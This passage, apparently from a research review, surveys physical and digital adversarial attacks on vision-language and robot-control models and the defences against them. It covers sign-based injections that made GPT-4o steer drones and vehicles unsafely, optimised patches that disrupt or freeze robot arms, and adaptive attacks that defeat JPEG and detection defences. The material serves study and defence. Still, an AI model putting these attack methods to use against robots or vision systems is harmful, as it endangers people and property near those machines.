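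Without a sign, a drone in a simulated emergency landing always chose the clear roof over the cluttered one. When the cluttered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs. The researchers also photographed printed signs from a small real vehicle facing an obstacle. GPT-4o output the command to proceed for 87.8% of the photographs when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it was beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4%.

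The household stickers only had to raise a similarity score, whereas GPT-4o read the sign and used it as a reason for its decision. In one example, its response said that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, then interpreted "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that moving forward was safe. The sign doesn't have to name any object, and designers have no similarity threshold to adjust.

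One of the tests, on the drone system CloudTrack, was closer to object search. CloudTrack uses Grounding DINO to find cars and then uses a vision-language model to check whether each one fits the description. When the drone was looking for a Santa Cruz police car, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a black civilian sports car led the model to accept it. On images the researchers had not used to design the signs, this kind of attack succeeded 91% of the time with GPT-4o and 66.5% with InternVL2.5.

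## Can patterns placed in the scene mislead robots through their vision encoder?

Yes, optimised patterns in view of the camera have made robots fail most of their tasks, both in simulators and in a few tests on real robot arms. But most of these attacks only disrupt the encoder's features. There is much less evidence that an attacker can choose what the robot does instead.

### From exact pixels to a printed pattern

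An attacker who alters a digital image controls every pixel value that the encoder receives. In a real scene, the attacker controls only a surface, such as a printed sheet, and several things change how it looks to the encoder:

- Distance changes its size. A square that covers 50×50 pixels of a 224×224 image, or 5%, covers only about 1.2% from twice as far away.
- A slanted view turns the square into an irregular four-sided shape.
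- Lighting changes its brightness and contrast, and movement blurs it.
- A printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly.
- The robot's arm or another object may hide part of it.

An attacker who places a pattern in the scene does not need to keep it faint. An adversarial patch is an optimised pattern confined to one region of the view, where pixels can take any value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value can move by about 0.5 in the direction that helps the attack. For a patch covering 5% of the image, that averages 0.025 per value over the whole image, compared with 0.016 for a change of 4/255 everywhere. This first-order comparison is crude for changes this large, but it suggests why a small patch can be as strong as a faint change to the whole image.

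### Averaging over views

To make a pattern that works under many conditions, attackers simulate those conditions during the optimisation. Write x for a camera image, p for the patch, T for a random choice of position, angle and lighting, R(p; T) for the patch as it would then appear, and M for a mask that is 1 where the patch is visible and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is

$$\tilde{x}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot R(p;T),$$

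where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker then minimises the average loss over many images and conditions:

$$\bar L(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\big[L(\tilde{x})\big].$$

This method, called expectation over transformation, favours features that work in most cases, as does averaging over altered copies or over several surrogate encoders. But the pattern is usually weaker in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone, and it may fail under conditions the attacker did not simulate.

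*One Patch, Many Policies* simulates several of these effects. It varies the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast, then projects it into the views of a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. It also leaves out any part of the patch that a nearer object would hide.

### How the encoder's features reach the arm

Vision-language-action (VLA) models often get their visual features from a contrastive encoder. OpenVLA, an open model used in most of the experiments below, is an example. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, describe its steps:

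1. Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, compute features for each small square of the image. (DINOv2 learned from images without captions.)
2. A small network converts these features into the format of the language model's word embeddings.
3. The language model processes them together with the words of the instruction.
4. A final stage turns the result into a movement command, such as seven numbers that control the arm and gripper.

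SigLIP's text encoder is not used, and no step compares an image embedding with a text embedding, so an attacker has no match score to raise above a threshold.

The attack can still reach the actions because the language model receives the camera image only as these features. If a patch changes the features by Δf, a small change in the action is approximately

$$\Delta a\approx J\,\Delta f,$$

where the matrix J describes how strongly each feature affects each part of the action. An attacker who knows only the encoder can make Δf large and will probably change the action somehow. Choosing the new action also requires information about J, from either the rest of the model or its outputs.

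### Disrupting features with a patch

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, made patches using only a VLA model's encoders. One part of their objective measures how much the patch changes the match between the image and the instruction:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|.$$

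Here pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the features of image square i without and with the patch, and wⱼ is the embedding of word j. The attack maximizes this sum. Because of the absolute value, a rise in a cosine counts as much as a fall, so the objective does not pull the image towards any chosen text. The other part of the objective pushes each square's features away from their original values.

Xu and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects. They ran 500 attempts in each of four groups of tasks and repeated the test three times. The table gives average failure rates across the four groups.

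| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0, a separate model | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

A random, unoptimised patch nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, so a study that doesn't test one as a control can overstate how much its attack adds.

Patches worked on OpenVLA whether they were optimized only to change the visual features or only to change the match with the instruction. π0 failed more often as the attack put more weight on changing the visual features. The patches tended to look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders have overfitted to arms, which appear in nearly all the training images.

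Access to the exact encoder also mattered. Patches made on the base version of each model and tested on the fine-tuned version caused average failure rates of about 75%, 30% and 24%. The rate for π0 was only slightly higher than with a random patch.

The researchers did not test on a physical robot. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, and the researchers put a separate patch into each camera's image. A single printed patch would have to work in both views.

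### VLA-Fool and cross-modal misalignment

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Its cross-modal attack changes the image and the instruction together. The attack uses almost the same measure as Xu and colleagues used, except that the altered words also appear in the second cosine. It has no target text, and the researchers did not test it on a physical robot.

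The robot failed in 90% to 100% of attempts in every combination of task groups tested, but the results don't include a failure rate without an attack. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA already failed 12% to 48% of the time without a patch, depending on the task group. The time limit may also have added failures, because Yan and colleagues stopped each attempt after 200 steps, while Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, allowed 220 to 520 steps for the same four groups.

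Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the link between image and instruction is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail, but their other results give reason to doubt that it is necessary. A patch on the robot's arm, which they optimised only to change the robot's actions, also caused failure in every attempt. Salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no optimisation, caused failure in 85% of attempts. These changes may also disturb the link, but the experiment does not separate that effect from general damage to the image.

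The attack also requires changing the instruction, which someone who only places an object in the scene usually cannot do.

### Patches for models the attacker cannot inspect

Lu and colleagues optimised a patch on OpenVLA and tested it on other models. They expected it to transfer because a linear map from OpenVLA's features explained about 65% of the variation in another model's features. If A is such a map, Δz is the change in the first model's features and Δg the change in the other's, then

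$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert-\varepsilon_E.$$

σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction, and ε_E bounds the change that the map does not account for. A large disturbance in the first model therefore also disturbs the other, unless σ_min(A) is close to zero or ε_E is large. The bound covers only the size of the disturbance, so it does not guarantee control over what the robot does.

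Their objective disturbs the features, draws the language model's attention to the patch, and includes a text term, which the attack increases:

$$L_{\text{text}}=\alpha\log\sum_{k}e^{\,v\cdot a_k/\tau}-\beta\,v\cdot t.$$

Here v is the patch's average feature vector, the aₖ are embeddings of general words such as "pick up", "open" and "left", and t represents the instruction. The patch's feature vector moves towards whichever general words are easiest to reach and away from the instruction.

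This patch is closer to text alignment than the others, but it names no object. The researchers counted how often the robot failed, not how often it did what one of the words describes. The text term contributed little. In one test, removing it from the objective lowered the robot's failure rate from 38.5% to 36.5%. Without the terms that disturb the features, the rate was 14.3%.

The next table gives average failure rates in the LIBERO simulator. The patch in the last column was optimised on images from a real robot but tested in simulation.

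| Attacked model | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real-robot images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 1.8% | 94.3% | 59.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 3.0% | 56.5% | 38.5% |
| π0 | 8.0% | 14.0% | 16.5% |

The patch transferred well to models closely related to OpenVLA but barely affected π0. It raised π0's failure rate by 6 to 8.5 points, while the random patch in the study by Xu and colleagues raised it by nearly 5.

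*One Patch, Many Policies* attacked π0 more successfully. Its patches made π0 fail about 75% of the time, compared with 7% without a patch and 24% with a random one. The researchers optimised these patches on a different robot model and put them under the object the robot had to handle. In the same position, a patch made with the objective from Lu and colleagues caused failure 51% of the time, so placement probably explains part of the improvement.

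Larger patches were also more effective. Against OpenVLA-OFT, patches from real-robot images caused failure in 20% of attempts when they covered 3% of the view, 38.5% at 5%, and 79% at 10%. Moving a camera about 40% farther away halves the area a patch covers, so a printed patch could lose much of its effect over a short distance.

### Tests on real robots

The clearest physical results come from Wang and colleagues. Their attacker sees only the first few frames of a task before choosing one fixed patch. The attacker optimizes the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. This disrupts the robot but doesn't steer it toward a different object.

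In LIBERO, patches based on the first 30 frames made OpenVLA fail in 81% of attempts, and patches based on only ten frames made it fail in 59%. JPEG compression and blurring barely changed the result, although compression had stopped most of the faint whole-image changes tested on ImageBind from working.

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues used an industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA, with an overhead camera. They printed a patch 18 centimetres wide and mounted it facing the camera. Over 50 attempts per condition, the patch raised the failure rate from 28% to 88% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 42% to 92% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

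These effects are large, but the patch faced the camera almost directly, which favours the attack. The physical test also had no plain or random patch for comparison. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 21 points. The 50- and 60-point increases here are much larger, so the pattern itself probably mattered.

Lu and colleagues also tried their patch on a real robot, which failed all three attempts at each of three tasks. They showed successful runs without the patch but gave no success rate for that condition. *One Patch, Many Policies* also reports that printed patches disrupted a real robot's tasks.

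Lu and colleagues give several reasons why real robots are harder to attack than simulated ones. Real camera images have more clutter, noise, blur and distortion. A real robot also smooths its movements, which can partly correct a few wrong commands.

### Choosing an action, or the object that the robot fails to handle

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, a method that gives the attacker control over the robot's movement. DURA uses an image generator to make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, and optimises the patch to produce a chosen action, such as freezing or moving forward. It can work from the robot model's action outputs alone, in which case it uses about 200,000 queries per patch by default.

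When made without access to gradients, the patches caused OpenVLA to fail in 86% of simulated attempts, compared with 23.5% without a patch and 39.5% with the original picture. The picture's presence therefore explains only a small part of the effect. A failed task does not prove that the robot made the target movement, so Han and colleagues also measured how often its actions matched the target, and they describe the match as high.

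They then tested a printed patch on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, continued when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back, which is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop. But freezing takes the same command in every scene. Reaching for a particular object takes different movements depending on where the object and the arm are, so a single fixed target action cannot specify which object to take.

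*One Patch, Many Policies* lets the attacker choose which object to put a patch under, but not a target text or action. The patch is optimized only to disturb the model's internal features just before the model produces an action. In tasks where the robot had to handle two objects in turn, the researchers moved the patch from under the first object to under the second, without changing the pattern. The robot then succeeded in only 7 of 300 attempts with one version of the patch and 10 of 300 with the other. In 87% to 90% of the failures, it had still handled the first object correctly.

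The attacker can therefore choose which object the robot fails to handle, but not which object it takes instead. The test did not include a random patch under the second object. In the main experiments, random patches raised failure rates by about 7 to 33 points, so some of the effect may come from having any large square under the object.

### Adding and removing objects

*ADVEDM* (2025) comes closer to letting an attacker choose what the robot perceives. It targets robots in which a vision-language model writes a plan and another program turns the plan into movements. The attacker needs the model's CLIP-type encoder but not its language model. The method changes the whole digital image by up to 8/255, so the change is not a pattern that someone could place in the scene.

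To remove an object, the attack first finds the squares of the image whose features best match the object's name. It then changes those features to resemble those the encoder would produce for blank squares, and lowers the whole image's similarity to the name. It keeps the features of the other squares close to their original values.

To add an object, the attack uses a generated picture of the object as its target. According to *ADVEDM*, a text target can't add an object effectively because of the modality gap, especially to the features of individual squares. VLA models use those features. An image can match "cup" as a whole without having squares whose features resemble those of a real cup.

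The researchers tested both versions on four vision-language models, using 100 photographs of objects on a table. The models wrote the plan the attacker wanted for 68.8% of the images with an object removed and 64.5% of those with an object added. Earlier attacks, which disturbed the whole image, often made the models reply that the requested objects were not there, which stops the robot instead of making it act on a valid but wrong plan.

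*ADVEDM* also includes demonstrations in which the models controlled a real robot arm, although the success rates come from the photographs. These results show that an attacker can change which objects a robot's planner perceives while leaving most of the scene intact, but not that a printed pattern could do the same.

### From failure to a chosen object

A failed task can mean that the robot froze, missed, dropped the object or took the wrong one. To show that an attacker can choose which object the robot takes, a study would have to record what it picks up in each attempt and compare the results with those for a random patch. If the table holds the requested object and four others, a disrupted robot that picks a wrong object at random would still take the attacker's choice a quarter of the time.

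None of the experiments described here reports such a count. The household sticker study recorded what the robot took, but in most successful attacks the robot took the sticker itself, which had a readable word on it.

Making a robot select an object the attacker has chosen is a more natural goal when the robot searches by similarity, because it selects whatever matches the request. But this attack appears not to have been tested yet with an optimised pattern in a real scene. The physical tests have used vision-language-action (VLA) models. They provide good evidence that a printed pattern can make the robot fail, and some evidence that it can trigger a simple movement chosen by the attacker.

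## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Adversarial fine-tuning (further training on attacked images) is the defence with the strongest evidence. It preserves much of an encoder's accuracy under small pixel changes, even when the attacker has the defended encoder's gradients, but it makes the encoder less accurate on ordinary images. Papers on several defences that process each image at test time report large gains with less loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but most of those results come from attacks that weren't designed to overcome the defence.

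### TeCoA: keeping attacked images near the right text

Each step of adversarial fine-tuning first uses PGD to search for the pixel change that most increases the training loss, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP, comes from Mao and colleagues' *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Write c_k for the cosine between the altered image and the text for class k, and y for the correct class. Leaving out CLIP's scale factor, the loss for one image is

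$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\left(-\log\frac{e^{c_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{c_k(x+\delta)}}\right).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss again, but training now lowers it for the correct class, which pulls the altered image towards the right text and away from the other class names. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of over 31 points in accuracy under attack across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They trained against a two-step attack at 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that later researchers got better results with ten steps.

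*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with TeCoA. TeCoA trains only on ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the match between images and other words. After training at 4/255, accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures stayed about the same, but accuracy on a set of car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. TeCoA's loss also ignores the length of the embedding, because it uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Chatbots such as LLaVA use the embedding without normalising it, so a change in length can make them perform worse.

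### FARE: keeping attacked images near their original embedding

FARE, the alternative from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no texts or labels. If f is the encoder in training and f₀ a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The new encoder is trained to give an altered image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The allowed alterations include no change, so a low loss also keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to the originals. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

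Keeping the embedding in place protects the match with every text at once. For any text embedding y,

$$\big|\cos(f(x+\delta),y)-\cos(f_0(x),y)\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_0(x)\rVert}.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues prove this for unaltered pictures, and the same argument covers altered ones. If an attack moves a picture's embedding by 5% of its length, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.10. But training reduces the distance only for the training pictures and the changes that PGD found, so it doesn't guarantee a small distance for a new picture.

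They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with both methods and tested it on 13 other datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Encoder | Training budget | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
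| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The attacks used 100 steps for each of two losses and had access to the defended encoder's gradients, so these figures are more trustworthy than most in this field. At 4/255, even the best encoder got only about a third of the pictures right.

These attacks counted as successful if they caused any wrong label. Forcing one chosen output is harder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA repeat six chosen sentences, using 25 pictures per sentence and 10,000 optimisation steps per picture. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with either encoder trained at that budget. The attack was much weaker with only 500 steps, so a short test could have made a poor defence look good.

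Fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, and the finished encoder runs as fast as before. The main drawback is a loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, which varies by subject. FARE at 4/255 lowered accuracy on pets from 93.2% to 87.1%, and on satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA's score for describing everyday photographs fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA.

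### Beyond the training budget

Protection weakens gradually as attacks exceed the perturbation size used in training. FARE trained at 2/255 kept 43.1% accuracy against attacks of that size and 20.5% against attacks at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised accuracy against the larger attacks to 32.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about six percentage points.

At much larger budgets, the attacker can again get a high score for a chosen text. In Yang and Zhou's experiments, attacks on FARE reached an average cosine with the target text of 0.24 at 4/255 and 0.35 at 16/255. A robot with a threshold of 0.28 would reject the first score and accept the second. At the larger budget, however, an independent model sometimes recognises the target too. The threshold comes from ordinary CLIP, but it should roughly carry over to FARE, which is meant to preserve CLIP's scores. TeCoA changes the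 scores more and would need a new threshold.

Some evidence suggests that FARE also protects against perturbations much larger than those used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues tested pictures that an attacker had optimised to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a perturbation size of 32/255, LLaVA complied with 28 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 16 with FARE. At 64/255, it complied with 36 and 23, respectively. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because better attacks of this kind may exist.

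### Robust encoders from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods change the training data, the loss, or the stage at which adversarial training begins. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial images during CLIP's pre-training, rather than in a short fine-tuning stage afterwards, and again when training LLaVA. It reports state-of-the-art robustness, but repeating the pre-training takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

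*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps the approach that needs fewer resources, but imitates CLIP's original training by fine-tuning with a contrastive loss on attacked web images paired with their captions. It reports that robustness carries over better to new datasets. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far an image's features may drift from those of the original encoder, and uses the original text encoder to set the limit for each image.

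*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) provides the clearest comparison with FARE. Its method beats FARE by an average of 1.2 points at 2/255 and 1.4 points at 4/255. It beats methods that train on class labels, such as TeCoA, by about 12 and 6.5 points respectively. TeCoA and FARE were much closer in the tests on ImageNet-trained encoders, so the larger lead may depend on the training data, which in this paper came only from the COCO photo collection.

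These studies do not establish a single best encoder, because their training sets differ and methods tuned for one can do badly on another. *AGFT* (2026), for instance, had to retune the learning rate of an older method because that method's published settings came from a smaller dataset. Still, two years of work since FARE seem to have brought modest gains over it, at least at these budgets.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

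Early results can overstate how well a defence works. JPEG compression stopped most of the attacked images in the ImageBind and AudioCLIP tests described earlier, but attackers who accounted for it in their optimisation succeeded in 88% and 94% of cases.

An ordinary attack minimises L(x + δ), the loss on the altered image. If the system first applies a defence D, an attacker who knows this minimises the loss on what the encoder will actually receive:

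$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[L\big(D_r(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where r stands for any random choices in the defence. Averaging over r gives the attacker a pattern that works for most of them. If D has no useful gradient, as with JPEG's rounding, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

The defence made the attack harder. On ImageBind, the adapted images had an average cosine of 0.40 after compression, compared with 0.77 for ordinary attacked images left uncompressed. But a real photograph scored only 0.29 with its own label, so 0.40 was still enough for the attack to succeed.

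The same adaptation also defeated a detector, although the attackers had not optimised against it. The detector relies on the fact that an attacked image's embedding usually changes considerably after a small rotation, blur or change of colour. On ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between an image and its altered copies was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for attacked images without the adaptation. For the JPEG-resistant images it was 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of ordinary photographs.

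An ordinary white-box attack on a fine-tuned encoder already takes the defence into account, because the defence is in the encoder's weights. A test-time defence adds steps around the encoder, which an attack on the encoder alone does not target. Accuracy under such an attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under a stronger attack that also targets those steps.

### Counterattacks

A test-time counterattack, or TTC, changes the pixels of a suspicious image again. It looks for the change that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is now:

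$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\arg\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon_c}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert .$$

The defender doesn't know the correct label, so the formula contains no text. The idea is that an attacked embedding depends on a fragile pixel pattern, and breaking the pattern often restores the right label. To avoid damaging ordinary pictures, TTC first adds a little random noise and uses the resulting change in the embedding to decide whether to counterattack.

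TTC works poorly against strong attacks. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested it on photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy with TTC was 78.8% after a one-step attack at 1/255, but 26.3% after a 100-step attack at 4/255.

Their own method, MAC, counterattacks several altered copies, or views, of the image. It makes them by shifting or rotating the image, changing its colours, blurring it or adding noise. For each view v, it applies another random alteration T and measures how much the embedding moves:

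$$d=\frac{\lVert f(T(v))-f(v)\rVert}{\lVert f(v)\rVert}.$$

A larger d means a stronger counterattack on that view. MAC then averages the match scores across views. On the same photographs, it reached 80.6% under the strong attack and 90.9% with no attack. With N views and K counterattack steps, each image takes roughly N × K forward and backward passes, although a graphics processor can run the views together. Kim and Um report that MAC is faster and uses less memory than defences that retrain a text prompt for every image.

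The attacks behind these figures used CLIP's gradients but did not account for the counterattack. The measure d also relies on the same sign as the detector that the JPEG-resistant images evaded, so an image whose embedding stays stable under small alterations would get only a weak counterattack. The ImageBind result suggests that such an attack could work on MAC, and it would be an obvious one to try.

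### Backdoor as Probe

A backdoor is a hidden reaction that an attacker plants in a model. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues plant one on the defender's behalf, so that the encoder reacts measurably to attacked images. They compare one layer's activations for 1,000 attacked images with those for the originals, and find a direction t in which attacks shift the activations but ordinary images hardly vary. They then edit the layer's weight matrix W:

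$$W'=W+\frac{r\,t^{\top}}{\lVert t\rVert^2}.$$

For an input h, the edit adds r multiplied by (t·h)/‖t‖². Ordinary images have almost no component along t, so their output barely changes. Attacked images produce a clear response along r, the direction the defender chose. If the response exceeds a fixed threshold, the system tries to repair the image in three small gradient steps. Two push the embedding away from its current position, as TTC does, and one pulls the layer's activations back towards their usual range.

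Wang and colleagues compared their defence with others on 16 datasets, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and a ten-step attack at 1/255. R-TPT, the slowest defence in the table, adjusts the text prompt for each image.

| Defence | No attack | Under attack | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3.4 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 34.2 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176.3 ms |
| Backdoor as Probe | 61.1% | 52.3% | 30.6 ms |

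Backdoor as Probe takes 3.8 milliseconds for an image that passes the check and 57.4 for one that needs repair, a large difference that the average time doesn't show. This suits systems that are rarely attacked, but an attacker could slow the system down by setting off the check repeatedly.

The pushing steps matter most for recovery, raising accuracy under attack from 22.3% with the pull alone to 52.3%. Against a stronger attack at 4/255, the defence kept 35.3% accuracy on general object datasets but only 8.2% on scenes. It hardly helped LLaVA against two attacks at 16/255. On a scale where descriptions of ordinary pictures score 100, it raised the scores for descriptions of attacked pictures from 21.1 to 24.6 and from 19.1 to 23.6.

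Unlike the other test-time defences here, this one comes with results from an adaptive attack. The attacker tries to cause a wrong label while keeping the probe's response p below the detection threshold τ:

$$\max_\delta\;\mathrm{CE}\big(f'(x+\delta),y\big)-\beta\max\{0,\;p(x+\delta)-\tau\}.$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, f′ is the edited encoder and β is the weight the attacker gives to hiding. On ImageNet at 1/255, accuracy was 60.3% on unattacked pictures, 39.6% under the ordinary attack and 27.2% under the attacker's best setting of β.

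The adaptive attack is not the strongest possible. It took only ten steps and was optimised to mislead the encoder before the repair. An attacker could also compute gradients through the three repair steps to find an image that still misleads the encoder after them. Accuracy against a well-informed attacker is therefore probably below 27.2%.

### Projection onto the text subspace

COLA, the method in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, changes the embedding instead of the pixels. It takes the embeddings of all the class descriptions, finds the main directions in which they vary, and stores these as the columns of a matrix U. It then keeps only the part of the image embedding that lies along those directions:

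$$\Pi(f(x))=UU^{\top}f(x).$$

COLA also makes several crops and other variants of the image, has a language model write several descriptions of each class, and compares the two sets using optimal transport, a method that finds the closest overall match between them. Under a PGD attack on ImageNet, COLA was 50.0% accurate, compared with 40.0% for TTC and 1.1% for undefended CLIP. Accuracy on unattacked images rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The paper's headline gain of 6.7 points over TTC on ImageNet and its variants averages accuracy with and without an attack. For attacked images alone, the gain works out at about 7.7 points.

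The projection itself is unlikely to explain much of this gain. If U keeps every direction that the text embeddings use, then for any class text y,

$$\cos\big(\Pi(f(x)),y\big)=\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert}{\lVert \Pi(f(x))\rVert}\cos\big(f(x),y\big).$$

The factor in front is the same for every text, so it doesn't change which text matches best, just as closing the modality gap doesn't. The projection can change the answer only by dropping some text directions or by affecting how COLA combines the crops. In a cross-modal alignment attack, the movement towards the target text lies largely within the space that COLA keeps, at least when the target is one of the listed classes.

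The factor is also at least 1, so the projection raises every positive cosine. A system with a fixed similarity threshold would need a new one.

COLA needs no training and no gradients at test time. It can encode the descriptions in advance, but it has to encode every variant of the image. The reported attacks optimised images against CLIP alone rather than the full COLA procedure. An attacker who knew about the random crops could average the loss over them, as attackers do for printed patterns.

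### Purification and voting

Purification passes the image through a generative model before encoding it, in the hope that the model reproduces the picture but not the attack. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) tests this on ImageBind with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it with some randomness. The defence generates ten reconstructions, runs the task on each, and returns the most common answer.

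One test of the defence used 100 attacked photographs from *Adversarial Illusions* and generated new pictures from the embeddings. Without the defence, a classifier gave the attacker's label to 62% of the generated pictures and the right label to none. When the defence used ten reconstructions and a vote, the classifier gave the right label to 43% and the attacker's label to none. With a single reconstruction, it gave the right label only 22% of the time, so voting contributed about half of the recovery. For ordinary photographs, it gave the right label 42% of the time without the defence and 46% with it.

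Purification also raised the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an attacked image and its unaltered original from 0.11 to 0.82, and lowered the attacked image's similarity to the target text from 0.72 to 0.12. This is useful for a system with a fixed threshold because it removes the false match.

This defence runs the autoencoder, the encoder and the rest of the task ten times for every image. Using more than ten reconstructions brought little further gain. The test reused attacked photographs from the earlier study, so their makers could not have accounted for the autoencoder. The autoencoder is differentiable, so it is easier to include in an attack than JPEG was, and the attacker can average over its random choices.

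### What a certified bound guarantees

A certified bound is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the system's answer. Unlike a test with particular attacks, it also covers attackers who know the defence. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p above one half, the winner stays the same for every change δ with

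$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The labels could be class names, or simply "match" and "no match" for one request to a robot.

The radius is small compared with the attacks described here. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. For a 224×224 colour image, this covers a change of about 0.4/255 in every pixel value. Covering a change of 4/255 takes a radius of 6.1. Even with p = 0.9999, that would require a σ of about 1.6, which is more than the whole range of pixel values, and the noise would obscure the picture. Covering a printed patch of 50×50 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 would take a radius of 43.

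Certification is also slow because the system has to estimate p by sampling. To show that p is at least 0.9999 with 99.9% confidence, it needs about 69,000 noisy copies, even if all of them get the same label. At the 3.4 milliseconds per image that Wang and colleagues measured for CLIP, this takes almost four minutes, though batching would be faster.

The ImageBind attack paper raises the more basic objection that no single limit on pixel changes can separate harmless changes from meaningful ones. It shows one picture that still looks the same after a pixel change of more than 0.3, and another that looks different after a smaller change. The researchers knew of no multi-modal encoder in practical use with a certificate.

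### Defending a robot against patches

Fine-tuning can also help vision-language-action (VLA) models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's image encoder with a loss much like FARE's, but trained it against patches rather than faint changes to the whole image. Averaged over four groups of simulated tasks, the failure rate under their own patch attack fell from 100% to 65.8%, while the failure rate without a patch rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. On the longest tasks, the defended model still failed 91.2% of the time under attack.

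RECLAIM needs no training. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use OpenVLA's own attention to find a patch and cover it up:

1. The system looks for regions that keep drawing the model's attention. It gives less weight to attention that the robot's arm and gripper can explain.
2. It tries up to nine edits on each suspicious region, such as blurring it, painting it grey or filling it in from its surroundings.
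3. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and make the model more certain of its next action. A different kind of edit must also leave attention elsewhere in the picture much the same.
4. It keeps the chosen edit as the robot moves, and compares the alternatives again every 20 steps.

The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in the LIBERO simulator.

| Condition | No defence | RECLAIM |
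|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey patch | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| Patch that maximises errors in the robot's actions | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| Patch that disrupts the direction of movement | 8.8% | 38.3% |
| Patch from Xu and colleagues | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| Patch from Lu and colleagues | 0.0% | 54.6% |

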